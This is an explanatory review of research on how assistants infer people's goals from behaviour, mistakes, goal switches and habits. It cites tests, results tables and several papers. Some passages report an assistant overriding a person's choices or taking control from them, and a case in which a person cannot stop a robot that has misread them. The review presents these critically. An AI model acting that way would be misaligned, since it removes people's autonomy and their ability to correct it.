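R = Σ q(g) × log(P(a | g) × P(g)) − Σ q(g) × log q(g)

Here q(g) is the probability the model gives to a proposed goal g, a is all the actions so far, and both sums run over the proposed goals. The first sum is high when the model puts its probability on goals that are plausible in themselves and explain the actions well. The second sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of q, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly.

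Suppose the model proposes the two tables as goals, and P(a | g) × P(g) is nine times as high for the kitchen table as for the coffee table. The first sum alone would be highest if the model gave the kitchen table 100%, because any probability on the coffee table lowers the average. With the entropy bonus, the reward is highest at 90% and 10%, the probabilities Bayes' rule gives for those two goals, so the bonus encourages the model to be as uncertain as the evidence warrants.

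The prior, P(g), addresses a different problem. Without it, a model could explain almost any action by proposing that the person wants to move every object in the apartment. In the household tests, another language model rated how sensible each goal was. It would give a low rating to putting an apple in the dishwasher, and presumably to other unusual things a user might want.

These tests used Online Watch-And-Help, the benchmark that Puig and colleagues built in their simulated apartments. The helper must work out which objects the character wants, how many and where, without being able to see the whole apartment. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on 20 episodes and tested them on 16, split evenly between setting a table, loading a fridge, preparing food and loading a dishwasher. At each step the model proposed ten goals, and Puig and colleagues' planner chose the helper's action.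 To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers retrained their best household model with one part removed at a time:

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| Without the prior | 17.0% |
| With one proposed goal instead of several | 10.3% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 5.2% |

The model without the entropy bonus could propose several goals, but it did worse than the model limited to one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since without the bonus a model tends to put nearly all its probability on one goal too early. Before any training, the same model gave a speedup of only 2.3%.

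The grid experiment had eight coloured objects, so there were 28 possible pairs to bring together. The helper's model proposed two pairs at each step. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no speedup because their guesses kept changing, while the two models trained with MindZero gave speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%.

This comparison favours the trained models because their instructions explained that the person always goes to the nearer object first, and the general-purpose models' instructions didn't. GPT-5.2 also seems to have had trouble interpreting the grid. When Zhang and colleagues asked it two-choice questions about what the person intended, it was right 50.7% of the time, which is about chance. Extended reasoning didn't change that score. Gemini 3 Flash scored 68.0% and the larger Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.7%, so better general-purpose models may be able to do this task without special training.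 The best trained model scored 95.0%.

Gemini 3 Flash did much better in the apartments, possibly because the household system had a separate program that carried the candidate goals from one step to the next, which would have kept the guesses steadier.

It also did well with the twelve human participants, students at Johns Hopkins University who did four of the household tasks. On average, they needed this many steps:

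| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70 | 47 | 47 | 114 |
| Small model before training | 56 | 58 | 43 | 119 |
| Same model trained with MindZero | 51 | 44 | 41 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 39 | 44 | 91 |

The untrained model slowed people down on two of the four tasks. On task B, they needed 11 more steps with its help than without any. After training, the same model saved steps on every task. Gemini 3 Flash saved more steps on three of the four, but its overall lead was small. People took 278 steps to finish all four tasks alone, 233 with the trained model and 224 with Gemini 3 Flash. In the household tasks, MindZero's main advantage over Gemini is therefore that it achieves similar results with a small model, which is cheaper to run and easier for people to run on their own computers.

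## When people plan badly or make mistakes

An assistant's confidence about what someone wants depends on how reliable it assumes people are. In the corridor with a door at each end, every step left adds two steps to the trip if the person wants the right-hand door. With equal priors, three steps left make the left door exp(6β) times as likely as the right one, where a higher β means the assistant assumes people are more reliable. The probability that the person wants the left door is then 99.8% if β = 1, but only 77% if β = 0.2.

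Suppose the person's true β is 0.2, so they step the wrong way 40% of the time. When they take three steps left in a row, they want the right-hand door in 23% of cases. An assistant that assumed β = 1 would expect to be wrong about once in 400 cases but would actually be wrong nearly once in four. The opposite error makes the assistant slow. If it assumed β = 0.2 for someone whose true value was 1, it would need 15 steps to become as confident as it should have been after three.

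A value of β that suits one task may not suit another. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) fitted β to the guesses of people who watched a figure pursue a goal. The best value was 2.0 when the figure spelled words with blocks and 0.125, the lowest they tried, when it collected gems in a maze. In the corridor example, the probability of the left door would be more than 99.99% with the first value and 68% with the second.

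Even a well-chosen β covers only one kind of mistake, because the Boltzmann model treats each error as a separate accident.

### Slips, short-sighted plans, false beliefs and biases

When someone makes a random slip, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, an assistant can't use it to predict what they will do next, except perhaps that they will pick the block up again.

Short-sighted planning produces errors that extend over more steps. In Alanqary and colleagues' maze, some gems are behind locked doors and each key works only once. One character wants the red gem, which is behind two doors. It uses its only key on the first door without collecting the other two keys, and gets stuck.

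A person can also plan well from a false belief. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) gives the example of someone who has forgotten where they last used their phone and so looks for it in several places that seem irrelevant to an onlooker.

Systematic biases repeatedly push a person's choices in the same direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, as people commonly do. An assistant that treats mistakes as random can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An assistant that assumes the wrong bias, such as a weakness for short-term pleasures, does no better. It might conclude that the student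 enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

Random slips tend to cancel out over many observations, but mistakes with a consistent cause don't. If a student misses five deadlines for the same reason, each one gives the assistant more evidence for the same wrong conclusion about what the student wants.

Backtracking shows the problem. Suppose a kitchen contains a kettle and a locked cupboard, and the cupboard key hangs in the hall. Someone in the corridor between the two rooms wants something from the cupboard. They walk five steps towards the kitchen, remember the key, and turn round.

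For a perfect planner who wanted the cupboard, each step towards the kitchen would add 2 steps to the trip, because they would need to get the key first. With β = 1 and equal priors, the five steps therefore raise the probability that the person wants the kettle to 99.995%. The first step back lowers it only to 99.97%, since the model treats that step as one more slip by someone who wants the kettle. When the person has returned to where they started, the ten steps have cancelled out and each goal has a probability of 50%. A human onlooker would probably have guessed that the person had forgotten something as soon as they turned around. By then, an assistant using the Boltzmann model might already have boiled the kettle.

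### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed a method for this problem in 2020, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It replaces the random slips with a bounded planner, who behaves as follows:

1. Before moving, the modelled person draws a search budget, which is the number of situations they will think through before they act. The budget is random. With the paper's usual settings it averages about 38, and very short or very long searches are rare.
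2. They search for a route to the goal. For each situation they could consider next, they add the cost of getting there to a rough estimate of the remaining cost. They usually pick one with a low total, but not always. The rough estimate may ignore locked doors, which is how a person ends up without a key.
3. When the budget runs out, they adopt the route to the last situation they considered, even if it stops short of the goal. This is a partial plan.
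4. They follow the partial plan without further thought. When it ends, or when something unexpected happens, they draw a new budget and plan again.

The observing program runs this process for many hypotheses at once. Each hypothesis pairs a goal with a plan the person may have made for it. Whenever the person moves, the program increases the relative weight of the hypotheses that predicted the move, and it extends a plan only if the plan has run out. A goal's probability is its hypotheses' share of the total weight. Suppose the program holds ten hypotheses for each of three gems (yellow, blue and red), and the person steps towards a key. If six of the yellow hypotheses, four of the blue and two of the red predicted that step, and the rest keep almost no weight, the probabilities become about 50%, 33% and 17%.

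From time to time the program drops hypotheses with little weight and copies the stronger ones. It can propose a dropped goal again if the person's latest position makes that goal plausible, so a dropped goal isn't necessarily lost for good, as it can be in Vered and Kaminka's program.

In one test, a figure collected a key, walked on, and then went back for a second key that it needed to reach the blue gem. The program first rated the yellow gem as the most likely goal, then switched to blue once the figure turned back. A Boltzmann model still gave yellow a high probability. Eight people judged ten paths, including this one, and six of the ten were inefficient or failed attempts. The program's probabilities correlated with people's average judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model's. Eight people is a small sample, but the gap is large.

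The researchers then measured how often each method ranked the true goal first. In each cell below, the first figure is for a quarter of the way along the path and the second for three quarters:

| Task | Candidate goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Boltzmann model | Boltzmann model with paths supplied in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 53%, 67% | 33%, 92% | 42%, 86% |
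| Keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 74% | 33%, 33% | 44%, 80% |
| Spelling with blocks | 5 | 78%, 91% | 42%, 56% | 73%, 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 65%, 87% | 5%, 5% | 94%, 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann model did badly in the larger tasks mainly because it has to compute the best action in every situation before it starts, and it ran out of computing time. In keys and gems, it took an average of 154 seconds per step and still performed at chance, while the new method took 0.86 seconds. When the researchers gave the Boltzmann model the figures' paths in advance, it could focus its computation on them, and three quarters of the way through it was ahead in every task. An assistant could never have that information, but the result suggests that the new method's advantage in accuracy came largely from needing less computation and from recognising goals earlier, at least on these paths.

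The inefficient paths in this test also came from the same kind of bounded planner that the program assumes, so the researchers tried other planners. In the keys and gems puzzle, accuracy late in the path was 73% when the simulated people's settings matched the program's. It fell to 53% when they gave up searching much sooner and rose to 90% when they had a better sense of distance. In the spelling puzzle, it fell from 87% to 43% when they used a much cruder estimate of how far they had to go. With five real people, each supplying 30 paths, it was 79% for gems and 73% for spelling. The model is evidently close enough to human planning to be useful in small puzzles.

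Alanqary and colleagues extended the method to cover slips and confused goals as well as short-sighted plans. For example, a person spelling with blocks might mean to write "pear" but stack "paer". Human onlookers recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were stacked. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because the blocks could be rearranged into that word in fewer moves.

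When the figure in the maze used up its only key, people watching became confident that it wanted the red gem, even though they could see that it would never get there. The Boltzmann model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow gem, the only one the figure could still reach. An assistant that made the same inference as the model would abandon the person's goal just when they needed help with it.

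Across all the paths, the extended model correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the maze (18 people) and 0.86 in spelling (27 people). The Boltzmann model did slightly better on pure slips in the maze and also did well on planning errors in spelling, where the figures had to undo only one or two moves. The onlookers often didn't notice what had gone wrong. In spelling, they spotted 70% of the mistakes when asked, but correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. People seem able to infer a goal despite a mistake they can't explain.

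Later versions of the method combine the two accounts of error. The word-guessing program that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published in 2024 assumes that the person searches only so far and sometimes slips, with β = 1.0. It can still be misled in the same way as people. In one scenario, the opening moves suggested "atom" and "custom", and both the program and the human guessers still gave those words a lot of weight at step 8, although neither was the answer.

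To handle false beliefs, the assistant must also track what the person thinks is true. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) builds a new model of the person for each situation from a description in words. The model can include their beliefs and how burdensome they find each action, but it still assumes they act efficiently given those beliefs. It could explain someone who opens the wrong drawer because they think the forks are there, but not someone who knows where the forks are and plans badly.

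### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes

All these methods start with a theory of how people go wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this theory and people's goals cannot be learned together from behaviour alone.

Their argument treats behaviour as the product of two things. A reward function, R, records how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns the reward function into behaviour, π, and contains all the person's skills and biases:

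p(R) = π

The assistant observes only the person's behaviour. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour. So even a complete record of what a person would do in every situation rules out no reward function. Whatever the assistant then does for the person, there is a possible reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

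Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the ambiguity with a poker player, Alice, whose decision to call could serve either of two opposite goals. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She may want Bob's money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand.

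When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. That doesn't help here, because some absurd explanations of a person's behavior are also extremely simple. One is that the person values nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that they value doing exactly what they do at each moment, so they never make mistakes. A third is that they want the opposite of what we think and are as bad at getting it as we thought they were good. This third explanation reverses the sensible one twice, which adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

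The sensible explanation, by contrast, has to describe human biases in detail. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the sensible explanation longer than the absurd ones. They don't prove this, and the length of any explanation depends on the programming language used to write it. But anyone who thinks simplicity is enough has to find a language in which it works and a reason to use that language.

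People infer one another's goals every day, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and think an assistant may need only a few weak ones.

### Adding weak assumptions

Shah and colleagues tested two sets of assumptions about how people plan. Both sets included the assumption that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The first added that the assistant knows the person's goals in some of those tasks, and the second added that the person is close to a perfect planner.

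They simulated people with various biases moving around small grids, in which seven squares gained or lost them points. A neural network learned to imitate each person's planning, and the researchers then worked backwards through the network to estimate the points. With known goals, the network first studied 7,000 examples in which the points were visible. Without them, it started as an imitation of a perfect planner and then adjusted to fit the person. The table gives the reward earned by acting on the estimates, as a percentage of the maximum:

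| Simulated person | Assumed perfect | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some goals known | Learned, assumed nearly perfect | Assumed perfect, exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Random slips | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Overconfident with random slips | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
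| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the biases did better than assuming a fixed model. However, the network was only an approximate planner, and for people who didn't slip, an exact calculation with a slightly wrong theory usually did better than a network with a learned one. The exact calculation was much less dependable for the six types who did slip, scoring 8.7% for two, about 48% for two more, and 83.4% and 92.1% for the other two.

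The researchers also removed the assumption that people are nearly perfect planners and let the network learn from scratch. Its average score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would lead one to expect such a drop, and the result shows how much difference one weak assumption can make.

### When mistakes are informative

A person's mistakes can also help the assistant infer what they want, if it knows what kind of mistake to expect. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers who had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they valued speed. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they valued speed highly enough and merged otherwise, so their behaviour showed whether speed mattered that much to them.

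There were four possible sets of preferences, so guessing would give the true set a probability of 25%. An assistant with the correct model still gave it about 25% after watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, but 50% after watching the driver who planned three steps ahead. (Both of the assistant's figures are geometric means implied by the researchers' error measure.) In simpler simulated worlds, seven of the eight kinds of bias had at least one setting at which the person's behaviour was more informative than a perfect planner's.

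The advantage depends on knowing the bias. If a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away, an assistant using a Boltzmann model infers that they value the two about equally. Chan and colleagues found that this kind of error could leave an assistant less accurate than if it had ignored the person and kept its prior. An assistant that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still often did much better than one using the Boltzmann model. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped.

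A small error in an assistant's model of how people act can lead to a large error in its estimate of what they want. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to push a joystick, this can happen even if the model is almost exactly right about a person in every situation. The proof uses an invented person who differs from the model only at the exact actions the assistant happened to observe, and real people are unlikely to differ from it in that way.

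The encouraging result assumes that behaviour changes smoothly and consistently as preferences change. For example, making chocolate more rewarding should never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the estimated preferences ≤ (2 ÷ c) × D

D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the evidence points to one set of preferences. If c = 2 and D = 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.01, and halving D halves this limit. When people with different goals act almost alike, c is close to zero and the limit is too loose to be useful. Even a good model of people therefore doesn't resolve which goal a person has when different goals begin with the same actions.

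Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The assistant had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so inferences based on a model of an expert pilot got the location wrong. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the model. But they were inferring only one number, and they pooled all ten players into one model. An assistant in a home would have much less data about each person.

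### Helping someone who is defeating their own goal

Children as young as 18 months will help an adult who has tried to do something and failed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to do the same, by helping people reach the goals they value most instead of the ones they appear to be pursuing. They also warn that such help can reduce people's autonomy, and say that assistants should have the consent of the people they help.

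The kind of help matters as well as the goal. If someone is about to waste their only key, the assistant could tell them about the second door, advise them to fetch another key, fetch one itself, or block the door. Zhu and colleagues built a simulated assistant that chooses between milder and stronger forms of help. Its user looks at an object in one room, then has to walk to whichever of two exits has the matching object. At every step, the user may forget what they saw. The assistant knows which exit is correct, but has to estimate how forgetful the user is by watching how they move. A user with a moderately bad memory looks at the object for longer or goes back to check, while one with no memory skips the room and picks an exit at random.

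The assistant could do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. It learned to leave users alone if their chance of forgetting at each step was 30% or less. Between 40% and 80%, it gave both reminders and directions, usually just before the user had to choose an exit. At 90% and above, it relied more on directions because the user would forget a reminder immediately. The assistant held back because of the penalties. If it had been rewarded for every success and not penalized for directions, it would have had no reason to withhold them. The experiment also avoids the hardest part of the problem, because the assistant knew the goal and what kind of mistakes the user would make.

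Outside a simulation, an apparent mistake may be a preference. Someone who takes the long way home may not know the short way, or may like the walk. Mentioning the short way can help the assistant tell which. Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the person doesn't know the short way, and that 90% of such people would take it if told. If the person is told and still takes the long way, the chance that they are mistaken falls to 29%. If the assistant instead forced them to turn round, it would override their choice and learn nothing about what they wanted.

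Armstrong and Mindermann use "overriding" differently. They say an assistant overrides a person's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves those preferences badly. Manipulative advertising is a mild example. But the definition has no neutral option, so leaving an imperfect planner to make their own mistakes also counts as overriding. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person, and acknowledge that their definition doesn't capture self-determination. If people also care about making their own choices, an assistant that considers only the outcome ignores part of what they want.

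An assistant could aim to keep people able to reach their own goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops such an objective. In its example model, a person acts partly from habit and partly by Boltzmann choice, and may have wrong beliefs about what others will do. The objective therefore depends on what the person could achieve with their actual limitations. In the maze, such an assistant would have reason to put a spare key within the person's reach, which helps even if the assistant has guessed the wrong gem.

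People also need to be able to stop an assistant that has misread them. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot build one of two structures from blocks, a square or an L. The person must first place a block that belongs to both. That move can't raise the robot's belief in the square above 50%, however rational the robot assumes the person to be. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the L, a person who wants the square can't stop it from building the L.

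## When people change goals or break routines

Most research on robots that infer people's goals assumes that a person keeps the same goal from start to finish, as Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues point out in *I've Changed My Mind* (2025). In their example, a mason is laying bricks with a robot's help when rain drives the crew indoors to put up drywall. The site is too noisy for the mason to tell the robot about the change, so the robot should infer it when the mason reaches for drywall screws, and stop mixing mortar.

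If the robot assumes a fixed goal, it keeps giving old evidence full weight. Suppose it considers only bricklaying and drywall, starts with even odds, and treats each action as favouring one of them by 3 to 1. After ten bricklaying actions, the odds in favour of bricklaying are 3^10, or 59,049 to 1. Each drywall action then divides the odds by 3, so the robot needs ten of them to return to even odds, or a hundred if it has seen a hundred bricklaying actions.

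### Allowing for a switch

The usual remedy is to assume that the person may switch goals at any step. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) uses this rule for N candidate goals:

P(the goal stays the same) = 1 − Δ

P(it changes to one particular other goal) = Δ ÷ (N − 1)

Δ is the chance of a switch at each step. Before counting a new action, the program uses the rule to move a little probability from each goal to the others. With two goals and Δ = 2%, odds of o to 1 become

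(0.98 × o + 0.02) ÷ (0.02 × o + 0.98)

and the new action then multiplies or divides the result by 3. When the odds are 98 to 1, the rule cuts them to about 33 to 1, and another bricklaying action brings them back to 98. However long the mason goes on laying bricks, the odds stay there. Three drywall actions are then enough to put drywall ahead:

| Drywall actions after the switch | Odds for bricklaying, fixed goal | Odds for bricklaying, 2% chance of switching |
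|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 to 1 | 98 to 1 |
| 1 | 19,683 to 1 | 10.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 |
| 3 | 2,187 to 1 | 0.94 to 1 |

The drawback is lower confidence and a stronger reaction to noise. The robot can never be more than about 99% sure of bricklaying, and a single stray action lowers that to 92%. If a bricklayer does something that looks like drywall work a quarter of the time, three such actions in a row will happen by chance once in 64 tries. A higher Δ makes the robot react faster but also makes it easier to mislead. At 10%, the odds settle near 18 to 1 and two contrary actions reverse them, which brings back the problem of a helper that changes its guess too often to finish anything.

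Δ can vary over time. *Agents and Devices* (2018) sets the chance of switching goals at step t to 1 ÷ (t + 1), which is 9% at step 10 and 1% at step 100. This does little harm if the person never switches, because after t steps the probability the model assigns to their behaviour is at most t + 1 times lower than under a fixed-goal model. But t counts from the start of the observation, so the model assigns someone who has just taken up a new goal the same low chance of switching as someone who has pursued one goal throughout.

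*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) compared four programs as they tracked a target that headed for three places in turn. All four identified the first place. When the target changed course, the two programs that allowed for changes of goal soon gave the second place a high probability, but the other two did not react. A program's confidence is unreliable at such moments. In a test in *Model-Free Runtime Measurement of Task-Relevant Information* (2026), a program that inferred an operator's goal ranked the wrong goal as most likely at the start of all 60 stretches of movement, and gave it a probability above 70% in 42 of them.

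Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDER 2.0*, try to detect when the operator of a wheeled robot with an arm changes targets. A neural network uses the last three seconds of motion to estimate whether the operator has just switched. If so, the program lowers its belief in the old target faster when the motion no longer supports it, and raises its belief in targets that fit the motion.

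In simulation, the network detected 96.9% of switches between driving destinations and 99.1% of switches between objects within half a second. It also raised 1.57 false alarms per minute of driving and 0.15 per minute of arm movement.

The benefit was small when the researchers replayed recordings of 100 trials by 20 human operators. On average, the program settled on the right driving destination 0.54 seconds earlier than its predecessor, which typically did so more than half a minute before the robot touched the target object. Most of that gain came from a task in which operators didn't switch goals. When they changed destination partway, the gain was 0.04 seconds. The gain was more useful when operators redirected the arm from one cube to another. The program settled on the right cube about 0.7 seconds earlier than its predecessor, which typically did so only about four seconds before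 contact. The recordings can't show how operators would react to help that changes course.

### Switches, detours and unfinished jobs

Suppose someone puts two plates on the table and then turns on the kitchen tap. They may have switched to washing up, or they may be interleaving two goals, washing up and laying the table by turns. They may be filling a water jug for the table, which is only a detour. Or they may have abandoned the meal and be rinsing their hands before going out. The tap looks the same in every case, but a robot should leave the plates out if the person is coming back to them, and perhaps put them away otherwise.

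The switching rule describes only the first case well. When a person alternates between two jobs, the rule treats each change as another unlikely switch. If the person has abandoned the meal and taken up nothing else, it must still assign the probability to a goal on the list, so the robot may go on laying the table alone. Detours need a different kind of goal, so Baker and colleagues modelled goals with subgoals along the way separately from goals that change.

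*Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) describes a program that allows a person to have several goals open at once. Each of the program's hypotheses lists the person's unfinished goals and the last step completed in each. A new action can continue one of these goals, start another, or, with a small fixed probability, belong to none. The program closes a goal if none of the person's actions match it for long enough. It can therefore handle people switching between goals or abandoning them, but it detects an abandoned goal only after a wait.

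Even after a person really does change goals, some of their earlier work may still be useful. Ghose and colleagues built a cooking robot that looks for sets of past actions that could all belong to one recipe. When none of the sets it is tracking fits any known way of making a dish, it concludes that the cook has switched dishes. It then discards past actions, starting with those that the fewest recipes share, until the rest fit a single recipe. The robot also tends to do the steps that many recipes share, which leaves the cook to do the steps that show which dish they are making.

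The researchers tested this on all 870 possible switches between 30 recipes. With simulated cooks, the robot identified the new dish sooner and wasted fewer steps than a program that used Bayes' rule and allowed for a chance of switching. In a single demonstration on a real robot, one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender, while the Bayesian program had difficulty identifying it until the last step. The method assumes that the person and the robot strictly take turns and that neither repeats an action, which would be hard to guarantee in a real kitchen.

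Sometimes the set of possible goals changes as well. In *ODGR*, Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024) call this problem Online Dynamic Goal Recognition. They describe a researcher with a day off from a conference in Massachusetts. The system first has to infer which town the researcher will visit, then which attraction in Amherst, and then which exhibition in the natural history museum. No switching rule can handle these changes, because such rules only move probability among goals already on the list.

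In this definition, the program first receives a description of the possible situations and actions. It then receives a series of goal sets, each followed by sequences of observations, and must name the goal in the current set that best explains each sequence. This separates the time needed to learn the environment, to prepare for new goals and to interpret behaviour. The time needed to prepare for new goals matters most for an assistant that has to keep up with a person's changing goals.

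Shamir and colleagues reduced the time needed to prepare for a new goal by training a program to reach three places in a small grid, then combining what it learned for each new destination, with more weight on places in a similar direction. Preparing for a new goal took 1.56 seconds, compared with 485 seconds to learn it from scratch, and recognition was about as accurate. They expect the method to fail where the best action changes abruptly from one position to the next. The definition also assumes that the program receives an outside signal when the set of possible goals has changed, so an assistant following the researcher would have to detect the change at the museum door without that signal.

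### Why people persist

People don't reconsider their goals at every step. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention differs from a desire partly because it resists reconsideration. People have limited time to deliberate, and they need settled intentions to plan their other actions around.

Experiments suggest that people sometimes persist with a goal for too long. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had 30 people play a game in which they filled nets with fish, crab or octopus. A net could hold only one kind and paid out only when full, so changing to another kind meant losing the catch so far. The amounts on offer varied, and switching was often the better choice. Every player was more reluctant to switch than a program that chose nearly optimally, and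 they became more reluctant as the net filled.

The reason for switching mattered too. As players got closer to filling a net, better alternatives and setbacks to their current goal both influenced them less, but the influence of alternatives faded faster. If the same is true at home, someone who has nearly finished laying the table is more likely to stop because the plates have run out than because something more attractive has come up. Using a single Δ for every step doesn't account for a person's progress or their reason for switching.

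When people switch goals less often, their switches are harder to detect. If the mason's chance of switching is 0.2% per step instead of 2%, the odds for bricklaying settle near 998 to 1, and the robot needs six contrary actions instead of three before drywall becomes the more likely goal. The delay is reasonable because most contrary actions will now be noise, but it is still a nuisance to a mason who really has switched.

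Overpersistence is also a systematic bias, and an assistant can mistake it for a preference. For instance, the assistant might conclude that a player who won't give up a poor catch of crab particularly likes crab.

### Habits as evidence

An assistant that has watched someone for weeks can predict a goal before the person starts on it. Patel and Chernova give the example of someone who has coffee with cream and sugar at 8 a.m. A robot that treats every goal as equally likely at all hours can't use the time to predict that the person will want coffee, or use the coffee to predict that they will want cream.

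In Bayes' rule, a habit belongs in the prior. If someone makes coffee on nine mornings out of ten, the odds of coffee are 9 to 1 before they do anything. That is equivalent to seeing two actions that each favour coffee by 3 to 1, so on the tenth morning, when the person wants something else, a robot needs to see two equally strong actions against coffee to reach even odds. If it starts the coffee before the person has done anything, it will be wrong that morning.

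Patel and Chernova's system, GAP, learns habits from a log of which objects a person moves and when. A language model groups the movements into named goals, such as eating cereal for breakfast. For each goal, the system learns the usual order and timing of the steps. A neural network predicts the next goal and when it will start, and a planner decides which objects to put out. The planner also learns how early the person likes help and which placements they tend to undo.

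Patel and Chernova tested GAP in three simulated households, using routines based on crowdsourced descriptions. The robot's actions changed the home and the simulated user responded, whereas earlier researchers had compared such systems' predictions with a fixed record of what someone did. In one version, a scripted user kept to the routine, skipped anything the robot had already done, and fetched objects from wherever the robot had left them. In another, a language model played the user and could accept the robot's placement, undo it, or move the object elsewhere.

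On a scale where 1 is perfect, two earlier methods, SLaTe-PRO and STREAK, scored 0.63 and 0.68 against the fixed record but 0.22 and 0.002 with the language-model user. The table shows two results as percentages of the user's normal number of actions. "Saved" is the number of actions the robot spared the user minus the number the user added to undo its work. "Disrupted" is the number of actions the user had to change because the robot had put something in the wrong place.

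| Method | Saved, language-model user | Disrupted, language-model user | Saved, scripted user | Disrupted, scripted user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 17.7% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 10.1% |
| SLaTe-PRO | 2.1% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 11.8% |
| STREAK | −159.9% | 10.6% | 20.3% | 48.3% |
| Language model alone | −174.5% | 62.1% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Perfect knowledge of the next moves | 44.4% | 8.2% | 51.3% | 8.8% |

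With STREAK, the language-model user had to do about 16 extra actions for every ten in the normal routine. STREAK's mistakes changed the home, which led to more mistakes, and the system then retrained on the results. GAP was much steadier, but help based on habit alone was still risky. With the language-model user, a quarter of GAP's actions prepared for goals the user hadn't started, and only 53% of those were useful, compared with 62% of its actions for goals already under way.

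No real people took part, and these averages don't separate ordinary days from days when a routine breaks. GAP's design suggests that if someone who is ill skips breakfast, the robot may put out the cereal bowl anyway. If the person puts it back, GAP stops repeating that placement for a while and gives less weight to hypotheses under which it was progress. But GAP can't observe the illness, so it may go on to prepare lunch for someone who has gone back to bed. Phone assistants that rely on routines can make the same kind of mistake.

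GAP adapts to a permanent change by retraining every five days and giving recent days more weight. But its training data includes the effects of its own help. If someone eats cereal only because the robot has already put the bowl out, the robot records another cereal breakfast.

### When the help changes what people want

An assistant's help can change someone's goal without changing their values. Patel and Chernova imagine a busy person who always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, the person may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead of scrambled eggs. A robot that has learned only the old routine would be poorly prepared to help with the omelette. The simulated users in Patel and Chernova's experiment could pursue a planned goal earlier but couldn't adopt a new one, so the experiment didn't test this effect.

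A harder problem arises when the assistant changes the user's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can infer both wishes correctly and still be unable to determine which to follow.

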